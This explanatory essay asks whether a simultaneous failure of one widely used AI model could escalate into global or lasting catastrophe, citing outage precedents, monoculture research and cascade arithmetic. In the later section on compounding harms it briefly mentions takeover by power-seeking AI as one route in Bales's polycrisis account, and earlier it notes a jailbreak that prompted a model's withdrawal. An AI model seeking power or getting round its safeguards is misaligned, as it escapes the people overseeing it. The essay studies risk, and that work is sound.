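# Whether the Simultaneous Failure of a Widely Used AI Model Could Become a Catastrophe

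## What a simultaneous failure is and what would count as a catastrophe

A simultaneous failure of an AI model occurs when a single fault makes many deployments of the same model fail at the same time. This can happen because a small number of companies train the models that many organisations, in different countries and industries, use to write software, answer customers, read documents and, increasingly, take actions inside other computer systems. The failures so far have been mild. People disagree about whether they would stay mild if hospitals, banks, utilities and shipping firms relied much more heavily on one model, even if the model had no aims of its own and the fault was accidental.

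### One model, many users

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The developer sets the weights during training. Most organisations that use a model never have the file. They send requests over the internet to the provider, whose servers run many identical copies and return the answers. Others rent the same model from a cloud company. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), customers could use one model from the US company Anthropic through four of its own products and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone with enough hardware can copy and run it.

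Many end users don't know which model they depend on, because a software firm has built it into a product with another name. The term for such firms in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is "downstream providers", as listed in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

The reach of a failure depends on where the fault is. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy of the model, including those on customers' own machines. A fault in the provider's servers doesn't affect anyone who runs a separate copy, but it can take down several models together. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic reported errors on five named Claude models "and other Claude models" at once, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a tracker page that quotes the company's status updates. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*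 describes a problem ten days earlier that began at login, with no sign of a fault in the model itself. Customers who need an answer are stuck in either case, but a broken login is much easier to repair than a defect in the weights.

### Why one shared fault differs from many separate ones

Suppose 1,000 sites, such as hospitals, each lose their AI system on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, there would be an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 3. Most days would have between 4 and 16 failures. A day with 30 or more would occur roughly once in ten thousand years, and the chance of all 1,000 sites failing on the same day would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

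Now let all 1,000 run on one model, and let the only fault be a fault in that model, again on 1% of days. The average is still ten failures a day. But on 99 days in a hundred nothing fails anywhere, and on the remaining day everything does. That makes three or four days a year on which no site is working. (Computer scientists call this arrangement a monoculture, after fields sown with a single crop.)

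A hospital that looks only at its own records cannot tell these two worlds apart, since it sees a 1% failure rate in both. When ten sites are down, the other 990 can absorb their work by taking on about 1% more each, but when all 1,000 are down, there is nowhere to send the patients. Better reliability doesn't remove the problem. If the shared fault occurs only one day in a thousand, the average drops to one site failure a day, but all 1,000 sites still fail together about once every three years.

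Real deployments fall between these extremes, because some sites have backups and some faults reach only some users.

### Outages, silent errors and forced withdrawals

An outage is a failure in which the model stops answering, so its users know at once. Outages are routine. In the 23 November incident, Anthropic identified the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix ten minutes later. IsAIDownNow put the total duration at 1 hour 18 minutes. UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) reports that two days later OpenAI's ChatGPT had errors across business, education and other paid plans. Both companies described "elevated" errors, which suggests that some requests still got through.

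In a silent error, the model keeps answering, but the answers are wrong and the users do not know it. Suppose 5,000 clinics each use the same model to summarise 40 letters about patients a day, and after an update it leaves out a drug allergy in one letter out of fifty. The summaries still arrive promptly and read well, but 4,000 of them are faulty each day, which adds up to 60,000 if it takes fifteen working days for someone to notice. The harm depends much more on how long the error goes unnoticed than on how long the repair takes. A silent error may also turn into an outage once someone discovers it, since the obvious response to a model giving dangerous answers is to switch it off.

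A forced withdrawal is the deliberate removal of a model from all its users, for safety, legal or commercial reasons. The clearest case so far came in June 2026. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received an export-control order. The order barred all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time. The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had added a separate filter against the jailbreak without changing the core model.

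The June withdrawal lasted far longer than the November outages. The model still worked throughout, but its return depended on a decision by officials. The effects also varied by user. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions in Anthropic's own products opened on the user's default model or on an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended in an error and requests from outside developers' software failed.

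The episode shows that an order can make a widely available model unavailable worldwide within hours. It is poor evidence of what would happen if organisations had relied on the model for years. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing Fable 5 as "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the model had been on sale for only three days. Hardly anyone could have rebuilt their operations around it in that time, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

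### What it means for a model to have no goals

Much of the literature on AI catastrophe concerns systems that pursue goals and get in people's way while doing so. A goal-less model performs tasks but has no lasting aims of its own. It will not resist engineers who try to switch it off or repair it, and it will not exploit the confusion during a failure to gain money, access or control. It also will not deliberately hide a fault, so a fault that stays hidden does so because the wrong answers look plausible.

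A simultaneous failure can still do a great deal of damage. Many models now work as agents, which carry out actions such as running commands, placing orders or moving money, and an agent can take a harmful action by mistake, very quickly, in many places. For example, several thousand purchasing agents could all misread the same stock figure and cancel the same deliveries within a minute. People would not have to fight the agents afterwards, but they would have to find out what had been cancelled and order it again, and switching the model off would not help with that.

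In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) makes a similar but looser assumption. He sets aside insatiable agents, such as a hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips, but keeps agents with bounded tasks, such as an AI chief executive that pursues shareholder value. Accidents remain possible under this assumption, and he mentions blackouts and hospital shutdowns. People and older software also have accidents, so he adds that AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than whatever it replaced. This could happen in two ways. The AI might make more errors than people but be cheap enough that firms use it anyway. Or it might make fewer but larger errors, because connected systems depend on it and all fail together. In the second case, as with the 1,000 hospitals, a model can be safer than people at every site and still create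 a danger that did not exist before. Bales claims only that such harms are plausible enough to investigate, and he puts no probability on them.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

The word "catastrophe" covers everything from a ruined quarter to the end of civilisation, so it helps to fix some levels.

1. A costly disruption. Work stops, firms lose money, and few people or none die. Every AI outage described above belongs here, near the bottom.
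2. A disaster with many deaths. Even 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, on the scale of a major earthquake, falls short of a global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that gave the field its most widely used thresholds.
3. A global catastrophe. For Bostrom and Cirkovic, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped unscathed. Their historical examples include the Spanish flu and the two world wars.
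4. An existential catastrophe, which is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" in the definition by the philosopher Toby Ord that Bales adopts.

Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately left the thousandfold range between 10,000 and 10 million deaths vague. Later writers tend to make the definition more precise. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives it as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more", which turns a clear example of a catastrophe into something closer to a cut-off.

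A failed AI model could in principle reach the money threshold without killing anyone, but a failure that cost the world $100 billion a day would have to last 100 days to do so.

Bostrom and Cirkovic also grade risks by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Any fault in a model with users everywhere has global scope from the first minute, but wide use alone does not make the fault intense. If a hundred million people lost access to a chatbot for an hour, most would barely notice. The dispute is over whether anything could raise the intensity. One candidate is second-order effects on social order, which Bostrom and Cirkovic say cause much of the damage in many kinds of disaster.

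The top of the scale is existential catastrophe, which Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides into three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse that leaves a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. Collapse matters most for a goal-less model that breaks down, since a breakdown does not put a tyrant in power and could hardly kill everyone except through a collapse. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse only if it is both global and irreversible, and places a global but reversible one at the level below. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Greaves, surveys the options, including whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value. In practice, people living through a collapse would have no way of knowing whether it was permanent.

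Death tolls and financial losses don't measure how long the harm lasts. The Spanish flu killed more than 10 million people, but the societies it struck recovered. It is therefore useful to have a separate term, "lasting catastrophe", for global harm from which society does not recover, or recovers only after generations.

### The much lower bar in EU law

The AI Act's definitions, as the European Commission publishes them, describe a "systemic risk" as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's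 provider to the firms that build on it. The term is therefore not a legal name for the top of this scale.

That definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives a sense of the scale legislators had in mind, listing major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. A week of serious disruption in one city would be a grave matter, but Bostrom and Cirkovic would not count it as a global catastrophe. The threshold for the Act's separate category of "serious incident" is lower still, since serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment is enough. *Article 51* of the Act classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" based on its capabilities, which regulators presume from the amount of computation used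 in training. The label therefore means that a model is powerful, and does not indicate whether its failure could kill millions.

The definition also arguably excludes some simultaneous failures, however far their effects spread. For example, a login fault could lock out every customer of a model but have little to do with the model's high-impact capabilities.

Can the failure of a model without goals start as a costly disruption and grow into a global or existential catastrophe without anyone intending it? This question excludes sabotage and models that scheme, but it includes bad luck. A storm, an epidemic or a war already under way might coincide with the failure, and whether a catastrophe would require such a coincidence is one of the main points in dispute.

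## The case that the damage would be large but recoverable

One view is that the simultaneous failure of a widely used AI model could not become a catastrophe. It would cost a great deal of money and perhaps kill many people, but people would repair it before the harm became lasting. Someone can hold this view and still think that AI models are unreliable and that far too many organisations depend on them. The view depends on whether people can repair and improvise faster than the damage grows.

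### The argument as a chain of premises

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. A goal-less model doesn't fight repair, so nothing undoes the engineers' work behind them.
2. An earlier version can come back. If the provider has kept the weights of the previous model, it can load them onto the same servers without first working out what is wrong with the new ones. Engineers call this a rollback.
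3. People notice quickly when a failure hits everyone. A single site with an odd problem might wait weeks for help, but thousands of simultaneous complaints draw every available engineer to one fault, and one fix then serves all users.
4. Users have substitutes: another company's model, older software, or people.
5. Losses stop growing once service returns. There is a backlog to clear, but the failure does no further harm.

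The total damage depends on how quickly repairs and substitutes reduce the daily loss. Suppose a failure costs the world $100 billion on its first day. If the daily loss then halves each day, the total is $200 billion. If it falls by a tenth each day, the total is $1 trillion. To reach the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic counted as a global catastrophe, the daily loss would have to fall by only 1% a day. But the total stays finite only because the daily loss is assumed to keep shrinking, and anyone who expects one broken service to break others will reject that assumption.

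The chain applies best to an outage. A silent error produces no flood of complaints to prompt a rollback, and restoring the old model does not correct the records that the faulty one wrote. If a model is forcibly withdrawn, engineers may have nothing to repair, but switching to another model can still help, as it did for some users when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5.

### Resilience in "AI as Normal Technology"

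Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give the fullest version of the argument from resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm." A resilient society still has accidents, but it prepares for them so that each does less damage.

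Many of the tools Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. For example, a hospital's ordering agent could repeat last week's order whenever the model stops answering. A circuit breaker halts operations when they cross a preset limit. Stock exchanges adopted new ones after the "flash crash" of 2010. They also want backups for critical components, and actions that people can reverse. If purchasing agents cancelled thousands of deliveries by mistake, an hour's delay before each cancellation took effect would give people time to reverse the cancellations before they caused a crisis. None of these measures requires making the model itself more reliable.

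They also argue that dangerous dependence will arrive slowly. They reviewed about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests don't catch. Epic, which makes hospital records software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Use is limited even outside such critical settings. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

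Slow adoption gives people time to learn, but they may still come to depend on one model. They also learn less about shared faults than one might hope, since even a hospital that introduces a model ward by ward sees only its own failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge two exceptions relevant to simultaneous failure. The first is a company that deploys AI and is so large that "it might take down civilization with it", such as one whose agent controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophically widespread data loss. The second is that applications built on one model share its vulnerabilities, much as computers running Microsoft Windows were infected by the same worms in the 2000s. They conclude that concentration is a bigger problem than accidents, and they favour competition, open models and a variety of regulators. Their optimism therefore depends partly on the world not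 relying on a single model. They also describe their forecast as the median outcome, and a catastrophe would be far from the median.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The essay is mostly about misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but its case for spreading defences across society, so that protection does not depend on any single chokepoint, applies just as well to accidents.

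### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Past failures make it easier to judge the premises about noticing, repair and substitutes. The best known involved CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company whose Falcon software monitors corporate computers for intrusions. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a new configuration file for Falcon on Windows. The file triggered a logic error that crashed the computers that installed it. CrowdStrike replaced the file 78 minutes later.

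In that time the file reached about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft attributed the wide effects to the kind of enterprise that uses CrowdStrike. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, banks and emergency services had trouble, and some factories and ports briefly closed.

Repair took much longer than the rollback. A computer that crashes as it starts may not stay up long enough to download the corrected file. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone had to fix each affected computer by hand, which took many organisations hours or even days.

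*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes from the inside how ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, recovered from the CrowdStrike outage. The group recorded 8,647 crashes across roughly 14,500 devices. Most recovered after a restart once the corrected file was available, but 729 needed a technician, who typically started the computer in a restricted mode and deleted the faulty file. Staff first reported crashes at 1:30 a.m. The executive on call heard at 3:40, and the technical staff learned by email at 4:45 that CrowdStrike was the cause. The main hospital closed its command centre about 30 hours after the first reports.

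Dennis and colleagues credit preparation and teamwork with keeping care going, but they also describe some luck. The patient records system stayed up partly because few people were using it at that hour, which meant that many of the servers that deliver it were idle and escaped the fault. The same update at ten in the morning might have gone considerably worse. The hospitals had also given clinical staff mobile phones a few months earlier. Many of the phones kept working, and nurses could use them to give out medication when nearby computers were down.

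Tully and colleagues measured the wider effect by repeatedly checking which of the hospitals' internet-facing systems still responded. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. More than half were either irrelevant to care or could not be identified. Of the disruptions the team timed by scanning hospitals' internet addresses, 58.1% ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours.

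This is decent evidence that hospital computer systems came back quickly. It is much weaker evidence about how patients fared, because the study counted unresponsive systems, not medical errors or deaths. Hospitals may also have had internal workarounds for systems that looked unresponsive from outside. Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation that could track such failures across the country as they happened, and they published their own figures exactly a year after the event.

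The financial losses are better documented. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes $1.94 billion of this to healthcare, $1.15 billion to finance and $0.86 billion to air travel. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) put the average loss at $44 million per company, but $143 million for airlines and $6 million for manufacturers.

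Insurance covered little of this. Parametrix expected insurers to pay between $0.54 billion and $1.08 billion, which would leave the companies to bear at least $4.3 billion. Many had policies with high deductibles and low limits. Estimates from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk modeller CyberCube, reported by Gorelick (2024), also left the vast majority of the damage uninsured. Even so, CyberCube's preliminary estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses could make the event the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, CIO Dive reported.

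The $5.4 billion covers only direct losses at very large US companies, so the worldwide total was certainly higher. Even ten times that amount would be only about half of one percent of $10 trillion. The financial losses from the CrowdStrike failure therefore support the view that damage stays bounded. The failure also shows that withdrawing a bad update does not always restore service. This may matter less for AI models that run on a provider's servers, because the provider can replace the model without physical access to customers' machines. It matters more for copies on customers' own machines, and for any device that a faulty model has left unable to start.

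### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A failure at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 is a closer parallel to the failure of a widely used AI model. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, passing on traffic and filtering out attacks. Part of the filter is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a "feature file" listing the traits used for scoring, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots.

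Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed access permissions in a database. The query that builds the feature file then began returning duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size. Cloudflare's software had a fixed limit of 200 features, far above the 60 or so it normally used. When the new file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw error pages instead of websites.

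| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites begin to return errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Two affected services switch to an older version of the software |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident of the cause, work on restoring an old file |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place and most traffic flows |
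| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare detected the failure in three minutes, but its engineers needed another two hours to be confident of the cause. For a while the database alternated between producing good files and bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, then went down by coincidence, and some engineers took that as further evidence of an attacker. Even when many engineers work on a single fault, they may investigate the wrong cause.

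The rollback then worked much as the optimistic argument predicts. The engineers restored a known good file, and most traffic was flowing about three hours after the first errors. Full recovery took another two and a half hours, partly because people who had been locked out all tried to log in at once. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 but did not estimate its customers' losses.

Cloudflare's older software read the same bad file but did not crash. Instead, it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away real visitors. The same fault thus caused an outage for some customers and something close to a silent error for others. Switching to the older version reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, because that version depended on the same file.

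There is less evidence on substitution. Most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that was also down. The news site Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected firms to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved providers, and what the planned fallback would be next time. These questions suggest that many firms had improvised, but we can't tell from them how well that worked. Another opportunity to find out came soon after, on 5 December, when Cloudflare had a further outage, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

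### What the research on monoculture supports

People who worry about many organisations using one model often cite research on "algorithmic monoculture". Most of that research concerns who gets a job or a loan, and it is less direct evidence for either side than its name suggests.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm ranks candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators' rankings are independent, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

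The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings have different top candidates, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate human rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though the two hires would have been better overall if both firms had relied on human rankings.

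An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, two of whom are equally strong and one weak. A human evaluator ranks the weak applicant first 10% of the time and second 30% of the time. The algorithm is more accurate, with figures of 6% and 27%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, and the weak applicant gets a job 33% of the time. If both use human evaluators, the firm that hires first picks the weak applicant 10% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm makes its own ranking and prefers the weak applicant to the remaining strong one 25% of the time. The weak applicant therefore gets a job 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of the time. This result is slightly better because the second evaluator doesn't automatically repeat the first one's mistakes. Yet a firm that dropped the algorithm while its rival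 kept it would reduce its own chance of a strong hire from 83.5% to 83.25%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result weakens the hope that organisations will keep using a variety of models because variety is good for them. Each organisation can have a sound reason to adopt the shared tool even when all of them would do better without it. The result is not about breakdowns, which Kleinberg and Raghavan mention only as background.

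In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are less worried about shared algorithms. They don't think we can conclude that shared algorithms are bad from a quick comparison with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk that the whole harvest will fail. They also find two other objections unconvincing: that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere, and that it gives people too little control over their prospects or too many ways to game the system. They find the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information stronger.

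Hedden and Raghavan's answer on exclusion shows why their paper offers little reassurance about a simultaneous failure. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing one only changes who those ten are. This reasoning depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that a job one person doesn't get goes to someone else. In an outage, the treatment that one hospital can't give doesn't pass to a patient at another, so there is less treatment overall. In a footnote, Hedden and Raghavan accept that similar analogies hold in computer security, which is closer to the case of a failing model.

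Some of their points do favour the optimists. A single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes trace back to one ranking, and the same is presumably true of many technical faults. They also suggest combining several algorithms into an ensemble, which could provide as much information as a variety of separate algorithms, or more, although they are unsure whether this is practical. An ensemble might average out one model's bad judgement, but it would not help much if every firm sent its requests through the same ensemble and the service running it went down.

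### What had not failed

The main reply to the optimistic view is that people recovered from both precedents using tools and skills that still worked. In July 2024, more than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected. Technicians could walk to a broken computer, look up the repair steps on a working one and phone a colleague. Microsoft worked on the repair with CrowdStrike, Amazon and Google, whose engineers still had functioning tools. At ECU Health, nurses knew how to give out medication and lacked only a screen. Cloudflare's engineers had an internal chat room and a good copy of the file, which they could push across the network.

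Dependence on a widely used AI model might take some of these away. Organisations that rely on it heavily may have let go the people who used to do the work, or those people may be out of practice. Engineers may use the same model to read logs and write fixes, in which case its failure would slow the repair. The precedents are not enough to judge how serious this is, because neither failure took away a tool that did people's thinking for them. They show that societies can absorb the loss of a shared component when nearly everything around it still works.

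Rollback was also easier in both cases because the fault came from a change engineers had made minutes earlier, so they could return to a recent version without it. A model could carry a flaw from training that shows up only in unusual circumstances, perhaps a year after release. The previous version might have the same flaw, particularly if the developer trained it on much the same data. Going back two or three versions might avoid the flaw, but software that customers had built around the newer model might not work with such an old one.

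Defenders of the view can answer that all these weaknesses have remedies. Organisations can keep a second supplier, rehearse working by hand and make sure their repair tools don't depend on the model they would have to repair. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, and it would probably work. But it costs money every year and helps only in the rare year when the model fails. They also acknowledge in their 2026 essay that the US government has so far done little of the equivalent work against misuse. They describe the policy record on resilience as "underwhelming" and list hospitals and power grids among the systems that remain under-defended.

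## The case that failures could compound into lasting catastrophe

People who expect a lasting catastrophe doubt that the damage would shrink from one day to the next, as those who expect recovery assume. Even if the model has no goals of its own, the services that have lost it may bring down other services while engineers work on it, and the public may run short of the staff, supplies and trust it needs to cope. If that went on long enough, restoring the model would no longer restore everything that had depended on it.

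The writing closest to this argument is mostly about other subjects, such as superintelligence, misuse or nuclear power, so it takes some work to see how much of the reasoning still applies when a model with no goals breaks down.

### Several harms that make each other worse

Bales describes a polycrisis, in which several crises happen together and make one another worse. He assumes that in the coming decades no single government or company dominates the world, that change remains slow enough for people to follow, at least with the help of AI tools, and that AI agents become common but none of them is insatiable. These assumptions exclude the sudden machine takeover that most accounts of AI catastrophe describe.

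He then makes three claims.

1. AI will cause several distinct harms, among them cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone.
3. The total could be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The second claim matters most for a failing model. Bales's main mechanism is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with all the others. During the worst of the Covid pandemic, for example, British hospitals had little capacity for anything else. Frequent disasters can also wear people out until they stop trying. Wealthy people may feel little urgency about a closed public hospital if they can pay for a private one. Unemployment can lead to unrest that weakens the state, and disinformation can keep people from agreeing on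 what has gone wrong.

An accident with a shared model would draw on that capacity everywhere at once. The size of accidents therefore matters as well as their number, and Bales points out that AI might make fewer errors than people and still cause larger accidents. Engineers who would normally repair a water pump in a day might take a week if they were already working around a failed model, and a hospital that relied on the pump would have to cope with the loss of water as well as the loss of the model.

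The third claim fits a breakdown less well. Bales drops his starting assumptions when he describes how a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. He gives three main routes: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI, and a takeover by power-seeking AI. The first two require AI that keeps working, and the third requires AI with goals. A breakdown fits better with a possibility he mentions in a footnote, that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, though the pandemic or war would then cause much of the damage.

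Bales aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible, not that it is likely. He compares his method to the way NASA studies how a space mission might fail without having to prove that it will. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, and he acknowledges that some interactions could reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. His argument is a good reason to study the problem, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on preparing.

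### How lost resilience magnifies an ordinary failure

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse," and that event can be modest.

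Some simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose that each service that fails brings down r others on average. The first failure causes r more, those cause r² more, and the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

provided that r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, one initial failure leads to two in total. If r is 0.9, it leads to ten, and if r is 0.98, to fifty. The original fault is the same each time. The difference lies in how well other services can manage without the one that failed, which depends on their spare staff, stocks and alternatives. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade (a chain in which one service's failure causes others to fail) may continue until there is little left to bring down.

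The arithmetic may also explain how the danger could grow unnoticed. Suppose a round of cost-cutting raises r by 0.1. If r was 0.5, the total rises from 2 to 2.5, which hardly anyone would notice. If r was 0.88, the same increase raises the total from about 8 to 50. A society could make several such cuts without trouble and conclude that the next would be safe too.

Kasirzadeh describes critical thresholds beyond which a small disturbance can cause rapid change, though she gives no formula. One of her examples is a bug in one AI model that triggers failures in systems that depend on it. She also describes "error cascades", in which one system builds on another's flawed output. For instance, one program might omit a patient's drug allergy from a summary, and a second program might read the summary and recommend that drug.

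Her main scenario is further from an accidental failure, because it involves an attack and many of the harms before it come from people misusing AI that works. It is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and eventually wars. An accident could perhaps cause similar blackouts, but to do as much damage it would have to strike a society that had already lost its resilience in more ordinary ways, for example by letting reserve staff go or cutting warehouse stock from ten days' supply to two.

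Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected. She cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a disaster to spread but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a year or two of the pandemic's start. Connections also let unaffected places send help. The formula doesn't show that the damage would be permanent either, because r determines how many services fail but doesn't affect how long they stay down.

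### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His leading example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply. Each problem was manageable by itself, but the operators couldn't see how the problems interacted.

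Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a cancelled lecture can be moved to the next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

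The two properties call for opposite remedies. Strict procedures and central control suit tight coupling, because there is no time for discussion, but complex interactions are better handled by people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening. Backups and safety devices help, but they also add parts that can interact, as in the Cloudflare outage, when a fault in a filter meant to protect websites took them offline.

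Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside apply Perrow's theory to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that AI may be even harder to run safely than a nuclear reactor, because engineers understand reactors fairly well, while nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces its answers. They add that people may take years to discover a serious flaw in a new technology. They therefore want AI developers to expect accidents and stop them from growing into catastrophes. The paper is mainly about organisations that build very powerful AI, but its reasoning also applies to those that use it.

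A shared model links organisations that believe they are separate. Suppose a pharmacy signs up a second wholesaler in case the first one fails. If both wholesalers process their orders with the same model, the pharmacy has much less protection than it thinks. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. AI agents leave less time to stop such a failure from spreading, because they can act on a wrong answer within seconds.

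Other sociologists have replied to Perrow that air traffic control and aircraft carriers have both properties but very few serious accidents, thanks to constant training and a habit of reporting mistakes. The accident at Three Mile Island wrecked the reactor, but the containment building held, and there is no good evidence that the radiation killed anyone. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect that a widely used model will fail in some way nobody foresaw. How much harm follows depends on whether something around the model limits the damage, as the containment building did at Three Mile Island.

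### Technical progress and the fragile world

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim asks whether technical progress might make collapse more likely. He builds on Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless, but sooner or later somebody might draw a technology that would destroy civilisation unless governments changed drastically, such as a devastating weapon that anyone can make at home. Manheim suggests that society could collapse without any such invention, because useful technologies could make it more complex in ways that also make it more fragile. He raises the possibility that this is inevitable.

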